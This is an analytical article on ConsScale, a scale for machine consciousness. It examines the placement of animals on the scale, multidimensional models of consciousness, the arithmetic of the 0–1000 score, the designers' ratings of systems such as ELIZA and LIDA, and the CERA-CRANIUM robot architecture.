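Monkeys, by contrast, generally fail the mirror test, although the designers give them as an example for level 7. In one study that Kohda and colleagues cite, two rhesus macaques that had become used to a mirror turned aggressive again when the experimenters moved it. The case for placing monkeys at level 7 is that they can learn to use tools. If they cannot recognise themselves, they have one level 7 skill but lack another, and under the cumulative requirement they can reach level 6 at most. In the text of his thesis, Arrabales Moreno compares level 7 to an 18-month-old child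 instead, but his summary table still lists the monkey.

A monkey that fails the mirror test, however, may just not care about the spot of paint. The same wrasse that scraped at a brown mark ignored a green one, and chimpanzees soon lose interest in their marks. This possibility weakens the case against the designers' placement of monkeys, but it also makes the mirror test a poor way to rank species.

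Research on apes gives the order some support. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had to predict what someone behind a barrier could see. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque inferred that others could not see through it. They apparently used their own experience to understand someone else's. ConsScale's designers explain the step from level 7 (a model of oneself) to level 8 (models of others) in the same way.

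But Birch and colleagues also note that there is very little evidence that any animal recognises itself as having mental states. There is more evidence, though disputed, that apes and corvids (the crow family) can work out what others see or want. ConsScale puts these abilities in the opposite order, requiring Lewis's "I know I know" *before* "I know you know". Perhaps the earlier stage is just harder to test in an animal that cannot talk, but the current evidence is better for the later one.

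Corvids are also good planners. California scrub-jays plan ahead when they choose where to store food. Ravens plan ahead when experimenters offer them tools or tokens they will need later for a task they would never meet in the wild. Some researchers have criticised these results, but Birch and colleagues think that learning from rewards cannot fully explain them. If they are right, ravens have some of the planning skills of level 5 and the tool use, and possibly the imagination, of level 7. Corvids' results on mirror tests are much less consistent. Two of five magpies passed, and the Indian house crow reportedly did too, but other crows failed.

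Some abilities appear in animals that are surprisingly low on the designers' scale. Rats will enter a colder chamber to drink a sweeter sugar solution, and the colder the chamber, the sweeter the drink has to be, so they evidently weigh one need against another. Experiments with iguanas and hermit crabs gave similar results. Weighing competing goals belongs at level 5, where the designers put four-legged mammals, but they would presumably have put a crab nearer to the earthworm. The crab experiments cover only a small part of level 5, since they do not show that a crab can suspend one task and return to it later.

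### Levels or dimensions?

The designers could correct individual placements by moving the wrasse up and the monkey down. A more serious objection is that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen made this argument about people in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). Doctors commonly rank states such as coma, light sleep and wakefulness from lower to higher. According to *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* (Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder, 2017), Bayne, Hohwy and Owen deny that people can be ranked by how conscious they are, as they can by age, height or blood pressure. One state may be higher in responsiveness and another in the quality of what the person experiences. If nothing determines how much responsiveness makes up for a lower quality of experience, neither state is higher overall.

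Suppose we score the minds of animals or machines on several dimensions. Mind A clearly outranks mind B if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. But if A is better at planning and B is better at recognising itself, neither outranks the other, so the minds are only partially ordered. ConsScale's designers accept a partial order among individual skills, then use the cumulative requirement to turn it into a single line of levels. That rule always gives an answer, but it reflects a choice about how to rank minds rather than a discovery about them.

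Birch and colleagues apply the objection to animals. Whether a human is more conscious than an octopus is, they write, a question that "barely makes sense". They would give each species a profile on five dimensions:

- Perceptual richness is how finely an animal consciously perceives its surroundings, and it differs between the senses. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed vision.
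- Evaluative richness is how finely it experiences things as good or bad.
- Unity is how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective. Birds lack the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of a mammal's brain, and most pigeons cannot use what one eye has learned in the upper and side parts of its view when they look with the other.
- Temporality is how far experience forms a continuous stream and includes remembering the past and simulating the future.
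- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world.

These dimensions may be correlated. Birch and colleagues suggest, for example, that richer integration over time might help a species evolve a higher grade of self-consciousness. But they want to find such links by experiment, whereas ConsScale is built on the assumption that they exist.

Models that describe consciousness along several dimensions have gained support since ConsScale appeared. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes recent theories as converging on such models, though their supporters disagree on the number of dimensions. Birch and colleagues have five, Jonkisz and colleagues have four, and Dung and Newen have ten, in a scheme described in *All animals are conscious in their own way* (2024). Birch and colleagues admit that no list would capture all the interesting variation, and that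 they cannot yet measure all five of their dimensions numerically. An engineer also gets no guidance from a profile of this kind on what to build first.

These authors all write about experience, which ConsScale does not rate. The objection still applies to a scale of abilities, because it is about whether different things can be ranked on one scale.

ConsScale also has a profile, but its chart has one axis per level. Each level mixes several kinds of ability, so a system that half-meets level 7 might use tools but not recognize itself, or the reverse. A chart with one axis for each of the four strands (emotion, perception and action, theory of mind, and learning) would be closer to what Birch and colleagues have in mind.

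A linear order is more plausible within a single strand. Jonkisz and colleagues propose four dimensions, including abstractness, which rises from seeing something, to being aware of seeing it, to being aware of that awareness. The first steps of ConsScale's theory-of-mind strand are similar, and each seems to presuppose the one before. It is much less clear why tool use or a store of learned reflexes should have a fixed place in the same sequence.

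### How far the designers' reply goes

Arrabales Moreno and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2008, when they agreed that their scale follows one path through a practically infinite range of possible agents. They chose this path because human evolution is "the most advanced example we know of building a conscious agent", and they deliberately left out "hybrid" levels outside the path. Arrabales Moreno's concessions about other roadmaps and radically different minds are part of the same reply.

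This is reasonable as a defence of a roadmap. An engineer who wants a human-like mind has only one example and may sensibly copy its order, as long as the order is right. But nobody can observe that order directly, and the designers infer it from children and living animals, so the wrasse is a problem even for this modest claim. If wrasse and humans inherited self-recognition from a common ancestor, it appeared very early in the human lineage, long before the abilities that ConsScale puts at levels 5 and 6 had reached their mammalian form. If wrasse evolved it separately, it can evolve in more than one way, and the human order does not show what self-recognition requires. Sogawa and colleagues lean towards the first possibility, since they expect the mental process to be similar across vertebrates.

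The reply is less convincing when ConsScale is used as a measure. An agent that lacks a lower-level skill is denied the higher levels and also gets a lower numerical score. That is fair only if the higher skills require the missing one, or if the agent is meant to develop as humans did. Arrabales Moreno relies on the second condition when he says that the scale is valid at least for most machine consciousness projects, because they try to imitate the mechanisms of the human brain. The condition does not hold for a game bot built only to win, or for a language model, which learns to use language without first having a body.

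## How the score from 0 to 1000 is computed

The ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS) counts all of an agent's skills, including those above its nominal level, so it can distinguish between agents at the same level. Arrabales Moreno says that researchers can use the score to compare machines from different domains, and that it could serve as a fitness function, the measure an evolutionary algorithm uses to decide which candidate programs to keep and vary.

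The calculation has three steps. The first gives each level a score between 0 and 1, the second adds these scores with more weight on the lower levels, and the third converts the sum to a score from 0 to 1000. The formulas below reproduce the designers' published score for every complete level. Scores for hypothetical agents are new calculations from the same formulas unless a source is named.

### Step one: a score for each level

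The level score Lᵢ expresses how fully an agent satisfies the skills of level i:

Lᵢ = ((nᵢ + 10 − Jᵢ) / 10)³, or 0 if nᵢ = 0

In this formula, nᵢ is the number of skills the agent has at level i, and Jᵢ is the number the scale defines for that level. In the 2009 version, the largest number of skills at any level was ten. Levels -1, 0 and 1 have no skills and always score 0.

Jᵢ − nᵢ is the number of skills the agent lacks, so if the agent has at least one skill at the level, the level score depends only on how many are missing. The last column of this table shows what remains of the level's contribution after step two, which squares the level score.

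| Skills missing | Level score | Share of the level's full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.729 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.512 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.343 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.216 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 2% |

The last skill an agent acquires at a level therefore accounts for almost half of the level's total contribution. Arrabales and colleagues intend the curve to reflect synergy by making each additional skill count for more than the one before. They call the curve exponential, but it is cubic.

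The formula does not quite achieve this, because an agent with a single skill at a level also gets credit for the difference between ten and Jᵢ. At level 10, which has three skills in the 2011 version, the first skill adds 0.512 to the level score, the second 0.217 and the third 0.271. The first skill adds the most, which is the opposite of synergy. Level 7, which has eight skills, is the only level with more than one skill where each skill adds more than the one before.

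Arrabales Moreno also wants the level score to measure how much of a level an agent has accomplished, regardless of how many skills the level has. But an agent with half of a level's skills scores 0.343 if the level has six skills and 0.216 if it has eight. A simpler formula, (nᵢ/Jᵢ)³, would have met both aims.

The thesis defines the ten in the formula as the largest number of skills at any level, but in the 2011 list that number is eight. Replacing only the ten in the numerator with eight would give a complete level a score of 0.512 instead of the 1 stated in the thesis. Replacing both tens would keep that score at 1, but a level with one missing skill would then score 0.670 instead of 0.729. The thesis does not mention such a change and still shows a curve for a level with ten skills, so the calculations below keep ten.

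### Step two: adding up the levels

The cumulative level score (CLS) is a weighted sum of the squared level scores:

CLS = (L₂/1)² + (L₃/2)² + (L₄/3)² + … + (L₁₁/10)²

A complete level 2 contributes 1, level 3 contributes 1/4, level 4 contributes 1/9, and so on down to 1/100 for level 11. The maximum total is about 1.55. Level 2 has only one skill, fixed reflexes, but it contributes more than levels 3 to 11 together, which add 0.55.

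The weights are meant to stop high scores at the upper levels from hiding poor scores at the lower ones. Arrabales Moreno says they penalise an agent that meets a level but not all the lower ones. They favour an agent that meets the levels in order, even if its skills do not reach as high.

The sum flattens faster than a logarithm, although he describes its growth as logarithmic. It would stay below 1.65 however many levels the designers added, while a logarithm grows without limit.

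### Step three: stretching the sum to 1000

By the end of step two, the complete levels are crowded together. Level 10 has a cumulative score of 1.540 and level 11 has 1.550. The last step spreads them out:

CQS = (e^(CLS⁵/K) − 1) / 10, with K = 0.97062765

The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The designers chose the other two constants, −1 and K, so that the score runs from 0 to 1000. When the cumulative score is 0, the exponential equals 1, and subtracting 1 gives 0. When the cumulative score is at its maximum, the exponential must equal 10,001 to give 1000, which determines K.

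The table shows the published scores of agents that have every skill up to a given level and none above it.

| Complete up to level | Weight of that level | CLS | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Decontrolled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 Reactive | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 Adaptive | 1/4 | 1.250 | 2.22 |
| 4 Attentional | 1/9 | 1.361 | 12.21 |
| 5 Executive | 1/16 | 1.424 | 41.23 |
| 6 Emotional | 1/25 | 1.464 | 101.08 |
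| 7 Self-conscious | 1/36 | 1.491 | 200.03 |
| 8 Empathic | 1/49 | 1.512 | 341.45 |
| 9 Social | 1/64 | 1.527 | 524.54 |
| 10 Human-like | 1/81 | 1.540 | 745.74 |
| 11 Super-conscious | 1/100 | 1.550 | 1000 |

These reference scores are the same in the 2009 and 2011 versions, because a complete level scores 1 however many skills it has.

According to Arrabales Moreno, the curve represents the synergy that builds up as an agent integrates skills across levels, and the score only becomes substantial from levels 4 and 5 upwards. An agent that completes level 5 scores about 4% of the maximum, while the step from level 10 to level 11 adds a quarter of the maximum. Each level adds more points than the one before, but the growth is not exponential, because the score multiplies by 12 between levels 2 and 3 and by only 1.3 between levels 10 and 11.

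Step three changes the gaps between agents' scores but not their ranking, because a larger cumulative score always gives a larger final score.

### A game bot from skill list to score

The *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page works through one example, the Unreal Tournament bot whose nominal level is 3. Under the 2009 list, the bot has these skills:

- Level 2: the only skill, so L₂ = 1.
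- Level 3: both skills, so L₃ = 1.
- Level 4: six of ten skills, so four are missing and L₄ = 0.216.
- Level 5: two of five skills, so three are missing and L₅ = 0.343.

The cumulative score is 1 + 0.25 + (0.216/3)² + (0.343/4)², which comes to 1.2625. The fifth power of that is 3.208, and dividing by K gives 3.305. The exponential of 3.305 is 27.25. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives a final score of about 2.62.

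The FAQ gives 2.69. The formulas do reproduce the scores listed on Conscious Robots, the website that hosts the scale, for the early chatbot ELIZA and two architectures, LIDA and Haikonen's, so the difference may come from an error in this one entry or from a slightly different list of skills. It does not affect the designers' interpretation that the bot is a little above a pure level 3 agent (2.22) and far below level 4 (12.21).

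The example also shows an odd effect of step one. The bot's two level 5 skills add 0.0074 to the cumulative score, while its six level 4 skills add only 0.0052, even though level 4 has the larger weight. Level 5 adds more because the bot lacks three skills at that level and four at level 4.

Under the 2011 list, level 4 has five skills instead of ten. The bot has one of them instead of six, but it still lacks four, so L₄ remains 0.216. If it also lacks the skill that the designers added to level 5, L₅ falls to 0.216 and the final score falls by about 6%, to 2.47, even though the bot's abilities are the same.

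It is less clear how to score an agent that has a skill but lacks the matching part. Arrabales Moreno introduces the level score on the assumption that the agent meets the level's architectural requirements. The bot's published list of parts omits the attention mechanism required at level 4 and the management of several contexts required at level 5. If those gaps cancelled its skills at both levels, the bot would score 2.22. Its published score is higher, so the designers must have counted the skills anyway.

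### The cognitive profile

A single number cannot show where an agent's strengths lie, so the designers also draw a cognitive profile from the level scores. The profile is usually a radar chart with nine axes, one for each level from 2 to 10. Each axis runs from a score of 0 at the centre to 1 at the rim. The chart leaves out the three levels without skills and level 11, so that a human-like agent fills it completely.

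Arrabales and colleagues compare the chart to a clock face whose hour hand marks the field's progress. In 2009 they placed most machine consciousness systems within the first three hours, which cover the axes for levels 2 to 4.

Arrabales Moreno added a version with horizontal bars, stacked with the lowest level at the bottom. He considers it better for comparing several agents because it shows the order of the levels more clearly and makes it easier to compare levels that are not next to each other.

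The table below gives the profiles of three agents in the same bottom-to-top order. The bot is the one from the FAQ, profiled using the 2009 list. Agents A and B are the designers' hypothetical pair, with the added assumption that A has no level 4 skills.

| Level | Game bot | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
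| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's profile has a gap at level 4 that its score alone doesn't show. But the profile plots level scores, so its lengths can't be read as percentages of skills. A length of 0.22 can mean six skills out of ten or one out of five.

### Agents A and B change places

Agent A's nominal level is 3 because of its gap at level 4, and agent B's is 4. Arrabales Moreno notes that A will score higher than a basic level 3 agent, but he does not compare A's score with B's.

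B scores lower than A, even though B follows the designers' progression without a gap and holds the higher level. A's cumulative score is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36, or 1.380, which gives a final score of 17.3. B's cumulative score is 1.361, which gives a final score of 12.21.

A scores higher than B because levels 5, 6 and 7 together contribute 0.130, more than the 0.111 that the missing level 4 would have contributed. Without level 7, A would score 10.5 and rank below B. The designers' description of A also fits an agent with four of the five level 4 skills in the 2011 list. With those four skills, A would score 58.0, nearly five times as much as B.

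Skipping a level still lowers the score sharply. With level 4 complete, A would score 200, so the gap lowers its score by more than nine tenths. The weights penalize gaps, as the designers intended, but do not guarantee that the score follows the order of the levels.

According to the thesis, a reader can deduce an agent's level from its score. It gives the example of a score of 2.83, which indicates level 3 because it lies between the reference scores for levels 3 and 4. By the same reasoning, A's score of 17.3 indicates level 4, which A does not hold. An agent at nominal level 3 can score from 2.22 to about 235. It reaches the higher score, which is above the reference score for level 7, if it has every skill on the scale except one at level 4.

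An agent at a given nominal level always scores at least the reference score for that level, because it has all the skills the reference agent has. A score below 12.21 therefore rules out level 4 and above. The score gives only an upper limit on the level, so determining the exact level requires the skill list or the profile.

The designers could have prevented such reversals by making the weights fall faster. If each level weighed a quarter as much as the one below, even a single missing skill would lower the score by more than all the higher levels could raise it, and the score would always agree with the order of the levels. However, skills above a gap would then hardly count.

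Agreement may not be better, since many engineers would probably rank A above B. But then the cumulative requirement and the score rest on different judgements about how much a gap matters, and anyone who reports both numbers should expect them to conflict.

### What a missing low-level skill costs

The next table shows the scores of agents that have every skill on the scale except those of one level. The last column gives the level a reader would deduce from the score.

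| Missing level | Score | Nominal level | Level deduced from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 57.1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 180.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 323.3 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 450.9 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 553.9 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 634.4 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 696.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 745.7 | 10 | 10 |

The first row describes an agent that has 47 of the 48 skills and lacks only fixed reflexes. It scores 0.005, less than a thirtieth of the score of an agent whose only skill is fixed reflexes. On a strict reading of the skill, a machine that had learned all of its responses could score this low.

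Lacking even one level 3 skill greatly lowers an agent's score. An agent with all the skills of levels 2 to 10 scores 745.7. Without one of the seven level 3 skills, it scores 40.4, slightly less than an agent that stops at level 5. If it lacks one of the three level 10 skills instead, it scores 631.5.

Arrabales Moreno defends the emphasis on low levels by arguing that a situated agent is better off with sensing, adaptation and attention than with task switching and planning alone. This argument, which resembles the one for the cumulative requirement, is a good reason to value the lower skills, but it doesn't justify taking 95% off the score of an agent that is human-like except that it cannot, for example, choose what to store in memory.

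The steepness also magnifies errors in testing. One wrong verdict on a level 3 skill could lower a human-like agent's score from 746 to 40. For an agent at level 3 with no higher skills, the same mistake would lower it from 2.22 to 0.58.

The emphasis on low levels disappears, however, when an agent has just started to acquire skills. If an agent has only fixed reflexes, its first level 3 skill, such as learning a new reflex, adds about 0.0015 to its score. Passing the Turing test, a level 10 skill, would add about 0.0047, roughly three times as much. This is because level 10 has so few skills that the first one gives a level score of 0.512, compared with 0.064 at level 3.

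This is awkward for the proposed use of the score as a fitness function. An evolutionary algorithm usually works by small improvements, but a purely reactive agent's score would rise more from gaining the distant skill than from gaining the next one on the roadmap. Evolution would be unlikely to find the distant skill first, because it is so much harder. The main problem is that the next skill adds so little to the score that selection would be weak until the agent had several level 3 skills.

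### Counting skills without checking which ones

The formulas depend on how many skills an agent has at each level, not on which ones. Suppose two agents each have five of the eight level 7 skills. One can relate itself to its perceptions, actions and feelings, recognise itself, and plan with itself as an actor. The other lacks three of these skills, including self-recognition, but can use tools, imagine outcomes and report its mental content to itself. Both get 0.343.

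The formulas do not use the dependencies between skills either. The partial order helps to explain why skills sit at different levels, but the calculation uses only the level numbers. If an evaluator credits an agent with self-recognition but not with the body map that it supposedly requires, the agent gets full credit for self-recognition and loses credit for one level 6 skill. It would lose the same amount for any other missing level 6 skill, including one unrelated to self-recognition.

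The cubic in step one also gives the same synergy bonus to every combination of skills at a level. At level 9, combining telling lies with adapting the environment earns the same bonus as combining telling lies with learning new ways to lie, although only the second pair is obviously related.

The designers chose the cube, the square, the fifth power and the weights to represent their idea of synergy, rather than estimating them from measurements of how much better agents perform when they combine skills. Other choices would represent the idea equally well but give quite different numbers. If step three used the fourth power of the cumulative score instead of the fifth, with K adjusted to keep the maximum at 1000, a complete level 7 agent would score 269 instead of 200. With the first power it would score 707.

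So a score of 200 does not represent twice as much of anything as a score of 100. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues call the score "orientative" and do not claim that kind of precision. The two decimal places in the published figures come from the arithmetic and do not indicate how accurate the measurement is.

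## Ratings of existing architectures from their designs

A computer calculates an agent's score within milliseconds once somebody has decided which skills the agent has. Making that decision is the hard part, and Arrabales Moreno describes two ways to do it.

A standard evaluation requires a working agent. The evaluator inspects it for the required parts, devises behavioural tests that suit its domain, and credits only the skills it demonstrates. In a simplified evaluation, the evaluator reads a detailed description of the system, infers which parts and skills it has or would have, and enters them in the calculator. This method can therefore also rate a machine that has not been built.

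| | Simplified evaluation | Standard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Models, designs and working agents | Working agents only |
| Requires | A detailed description | The agent, a test environment, tests for the skills, and tools for inspection |
| Effort | Low | High |
| Accuracy, in the designers' view | Low: an optimistic estimate of potential | High: a realistic measure |
| Tied to one domain | No | Yes |

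Both methods produce a level, a profile and a score in the same format, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which method the rater used.

Arrabales Moreno warns that a simplified evaluation gives only an approximation, and probably a very optimistic one. He recommends it for the early stages of a design, when engineers want a rough idea of what an architecture could achieve. He says evaluators should use the standard method for agents that already work.

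The simplified method also falls short of a requirement that Arrabales and colleagues set in 2009. They said a measure should combine tests of behaviour with inspection of the machinery, but a simplified rating involves no tests, and the rater may see only a description of the machinery. The designers' rule for catching errors is to revise a measure's hypotheses if high-scoring machines don't behave accordingly, but raters can't apply this rule to a machine that nobody has built.

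### Five systems and their scores

*The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (2010) proposed using a revised version of ConsScale to assess progress in the field. In his February 2011 thesis, Arrabales Moreno published simplified ratings of five systems as an approximate picture of the state of the art.

| System | What it is | Status in 2011 | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
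| ELIZA | Chat program from 1966 | Working | 2 | 0.19 |
| CC-Bot2 | Game bot built on CERA-CRANIUM, the designers' own architecture | Working | 2 | 0.51 |
| Minimal architecture for functional imagination | Control system for the robot CRONOS and its simulated counterpart, SIMNOS | Working | 4 | 12.37 |
| LIDA | Model of cognition based on global workspace theory | Partly implemented | 6 | 102.27 |
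| Haikonen's architecture | Design for a machine made of associative neurons | No complete implementation | 6 | 114.39 |

The published formulas give these scores only if both tens in the formula for the level score are changed to eights. With that change, the skills listed for the first four systems give exactly the published scores. For Haikonen's architecture, however, the five listed level 7 skills would give 105.7, while the published score of 114.39 corresponds to six. The recalculated scores below also use eight.

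In 2008, Arrabales and colleagues judged that most existing agents fell between levels 2 and 4. They thought level 5 was within reach of the technology of the time, but left open whether any existing agent fully belonged there. The three working systems in the table fall within the 2008 range, and nobody had finished building the two rated above it.

Five systems are too few to prove much, and LIDA and Haikonen's architecture were more ambitious designs. But we would expect this pattern if systems get credit for plans in simplified ratings. Arrabales Moreno also rated any system meant to develop over time at the level it might reach by the end, which makes the results even more optimistic.

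### From a description to a list of skills

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA picks out keywords in what the user types and uses pattern matching to build a reply from a script. Arrabales Moreno credited it with five skills: fixed reflexes (CS2,1), the selection of relevant sensory, motor and memory information (CS3,3 to CS3,5), and the accurate communication of mental content (CS9,3). He credited it with no form of learning. It lacks four of the seven level 3 skills, so it stays at level 2.

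The credit for CS9,3 is hard to justify. ELIZA produces well-formed sentences, but the skill is to communicate *mental content*, and a script that rearranges the user's own words has none. Arrabales Moreno writes that ELIZA "supposedly" has this skill, and adds that good sentences do not make an agent cognitively advanced unless a suitable combination of lower skills has produced the content. That is as good a reason for not crediting the skill at all as it is for giving ELIZA a low score. The mistake has little effect here, because CS9,3 adds less than 0.001 to ELIZA's score.

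The functional imagination architecture's most striking skill is better supported. This is CS7,6, the use of imagined states in planning. Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland gave a robot a mechanism for simulating its own actions and what it would sense as a result, and the robot behaves better with it. This is close to the definition of CS7,6, so "imagination" describes something the machine does.

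Arrabales Moreno credited this architecture with all 13 skills up to level 4 and with six higher ones:

- reinforcement learning (CS5,4)
- an accurate map of its body (CS6,4)
- relating the self to perception and to action (CS7,1 and CS7,2)
- planning with itself as an actor (CS7,5)
- imagination (CS7,6)

He did not credit it with task switching or any of the emotional skills of level 6. It therefore ranks at level 4, and its six higher-level skills raise its score only 0.16 above that of an agent with no skills beyond level 4. A later architecture by Marques, with memory and multi-step plans, also gained task switching (CS5,1).

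The rater had much less information about the two unfinished designs. Doan's article *Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines* describes how a Haikonen machine might achieve consciousness "once built". Haikonen had by then developed some microchips as a first step. In Doan's example, the machine's cameras focus on a yellow ball, and a circuit turns the pattern of pixels into an array of perhaps 10,000 signals. The rest of the machine works by association. Haikonen explains in *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan* that his artificial neurons form associative memories, an old invention that had not become popular because interference limits how much such a memory can hold.

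Arrabales Moreno credited this design with all 25 skills up to level 6, CS9,3, and five skills at level 7, including self-recognition (CS7,4). Yet he writes, citing Doan, that one could argue that a concept of self might emerge as the machine builds up its own picture of the world. He says that only extensive tests of a complete machine would show whether it can reach level 7. If it is uncertain whether the machine would have a concept of self, its ability to recognise itself is just as uncertain, but he treats self-recognition as settled in the rating.

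He similarly gave LIDA credit for relating the self to perception, action and feelings (CS7,1 to CS7,3), although he reports, citing a personal communication from Stan Franklin, that the modules for various aspects of a conscious self had not yet been implemented. He also gave it credit for every emotional skill of level 6, including emotions that affect the agent's body (CS6,2). An evaluator could test a working robot for this skill by inducing the emotion and looking for the effect, but can rate an unfinished model only from the design's description of what its emotions will do.

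A rater can therefore credit an agent with a skill because a component is labelled "emotion" or "self", without checking that the component deserves its name. A stricter rater could ask what the agent would be unable to do without that component. This question has a clear answer for the imagination architecture, since the robot would lose the benefit that internal simulation brings to its behaviour, but it may not yet have one for a component that exists only as a box in a diagram.

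### Would a second rater agree?

Arrabales Moreno does not report that anyone else repeated his ratings. He had good access to the people behind the systems. Haikonen helped him during a research stay at Nokia in Helsinki, Holland did so at the University of Sussex, and he corresponded with Franklin. This probably made him better informed than an ordinary reader of their papers, but it did not make him independent. Doan, who was not one of the scale's designers, analysed Haikonen's architecture separately, but he was not a complete outsider, since Arrabales and colleagues thank him for suggesting the radar chart.

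Arrabales Moreno also rated his own system, CC-Bot2, and there is no sign that he favoured it. He placed it at level 2, the same level as a chat program from 1966, because it lacked one level 3 skill, choosing what to store in memory (CS3,7). With that skill it would have reached level 3, and its score would have risen from 0.51 to 2.46. He may have been strict because he knew in detail how the system worked and could see exactly what was missing. If so, a rater who knew LIDA equally well might have rated it more strictly too.

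The scale's designers rated some systems more than once, and their ratings changed. In an earlier set of ratings, based on the 2009 list of skills, they credited the imagination architecture with one skill above level 4 and LIDA with one above level 6, which in both cases was imagination. By 2011 the number had risen to six for the imagination architecture and five for LIDA. All nine added skills were already on the 2009 list, so new definitions cannot explain the change. The designers may have read the descriptions differently or drawn on newer publications about the systems.

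Neither system changed level, and their scores rose only slightly, from 12.24 to 12.37 for the imagination architecture and from 101.36 to 102.27 for LIDA. The ratings were this stable only because the designers changed their minds about high-level skills, which carry little weight. A disagreement about a low-level skill would affect the ratings far more.

Arrabales Moreno gives the selection of relevant motor information (CS3,4) as an example of a low-level skill that raters could interpret differently. For CC-Bot2, he takes it to mean that the bot rejects useless actions, such as shooting at walls while fleeing an enemy. For the imagination architecture, it could mean that the robot preselects movements that serve its goal, such as moving its arms towards an object it has to knock over. These abilities may take very different amounts of work to build, but they count equally on the scale.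 If a second rater decided that LIDA's description did not establish this one skill, LIDA would fall from level 6 to level 2, and its score would drop from 102.27 to 6.8.

Raters also have to answer yes or no even when an ability is a matter of degree. Arrabales Moreno mentions a robot that recognises itself in a mirror 70% of the time. He acknowledges that any cut-off for self-recognition would be arbitrary and suggests that a later version of the scale could give partial credit.

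Additional standard evaluations would not fully solve these problems because, as he points out, they allow precise comparisons only between systems made for the same setting. Of the two methods, only the simplified one can put a chat program, a game bot and a robot in a single table, because it ignores how demanding each domain is.

### Do the ratings support the order of the levels?

Arrabales Moreno observes that most of the five rated systems have fuller scores at the lower levels than at the higher ones, and takes this as a sign that the scale's order matches the constraints engineers face. He concedes that some dependencies between neighbouring levels may need refining, but considers it clear that the highest skills require the lower ones.

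His own lists of skills contain several exceptions. In the theory-of-mind chain, an agent needs self-recognition (CS7,4) and planning with itself as an actor (CS7,5) before it can model others as selves (CS8,1). LIDA received credit for CS8,1 but for neither of the other two. The imagination architecture plans with itself as an actor but lacks five of the six level 6 skills that this supposedly requires. His concession covers these cases because they involve neighbouring levels, but it does not cover ELIZA, which has a level 9 skill and none from levels 4 to 8.

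He could reply, surely correctly, that ELIZA does not really communicate mental content. But then the rating is wrong, and the same doubt applies to skills that other systems were credited with based on a description.

These ratings also risk being circular. A rater who believes that imagination requires attention and adaptation will tend to find both in the description of any system said to imagine. The resulting profile will show many lower-level skills and few higher-level ones, whether or not the dependencies are real. Only testing each skill separately on working agents could show whether they are.

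## The CERA-CRANIUM architecture and its robot simulations

ConsScale's designers also built working agents, in which they could add a component and see what changed. Arrabales Moreno describes both the scale and CERA-CRANIUM, the control system for these agents, in his thesis. CERA-CRANIUM is based on global workspace theory, and he used it to control simulated robots and the game bots CC-Bot1 and CC-Bot2.

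CERA-CRANIUM has two parts. CERA (Conscious and Emotional Reasoning Architecture) is a control system with four layers. CRANIUM (Cognitive Robotics Architecture Neurologically Inspired Underlying Manager) is the software that runs many small programs at once and gives them a shared memory, called a workspace. Arrabales Moreno wanted a test bed for models of consciousness. A researcher could keep the robot, its task and its surroundings the same and replace only the top layer, which holds most of the model.

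Most robot controllers only select the next action. CERA-CRANIUM also selects what the robot will consciously perceive next (in the sense of access consciousness). In *The awakening of conscious bots*, Arrabales and Muñoz argue that a system needs to settle what it perceives before it can choose actions in a human-like way. The robot experiments don't test this claim, because none of them measures how human-like the behaviour is.

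### Four layers and two workspaces

From bottom to top, the layers of CERA are:

- **Sensorimotor services:** This layer connects the system to a particular body, real or simulated. It reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors.
- **Physical layer:** This layer puts sensor readings into a standard form and keeps motor commands within safe limits. It contains the first workspace.
- **Mission layer:** This layer handles content that relates to the robot's task, such as a map of the rooms it is exploring. It contains the second workspace.
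- **Core layer:** This layer contains general functions such as attention and self-assessment. Its goals do not depend on the task.

The programs that use a workspace are called specialised processors. One might detect walls, another might predict a sensor's next reading, and a third might plan movements. Each reads the kinds of item it can handle from the workspace and posts its results there, an arrangement AI researchers call a blackboard. The processors cooperate by building on each other's results, but they also compete because the workspace gives priority to those with a high activation level, a number that estimates how much a processor can contribute at that moment.

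Arrabales Moreno supposes that access consciousness results from the interaction of ten mechanisms, including attention, memory, learning, prediction and self-assessment. No part of the design is labelled "consciousness". His experiments use only some of these mechanisms, and none of his agents has a long-term memory or a complex form of learning.

### From a bump to a percept

Suppose a robot drives into an obstacle, and three neighbouring panels of its front bumper register contact. The signal then passes through these steps:

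1. A sensor service in the lowest layer reports the three contacts.
2. A processor in the physical layer turns each contact into a simple percept. This is a packet that contains the reading, the time and the position of the contact relative to the robot's centre of mass. The system calculates the position from the known place of the panel, and adds two further vectors to mark the left and right edges of the contact.
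3. A second processor, an aggregator, finds that the three percepts have almost the same time and lie side by side. It merges them into one complex percept, with an average time and a combined position. The system now represents one obstacle instead of three contacts.
4. The complex percept enters both workspaces. In the physical layer, a reactive processor can respond at once with an evasive movement. In the mission layer, other processors can use the percept to update the map, which is a mission percept.

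The system processes a sonar echo in the same way, except that it calculates the echo's position from the measured distance and the sensor's direction.

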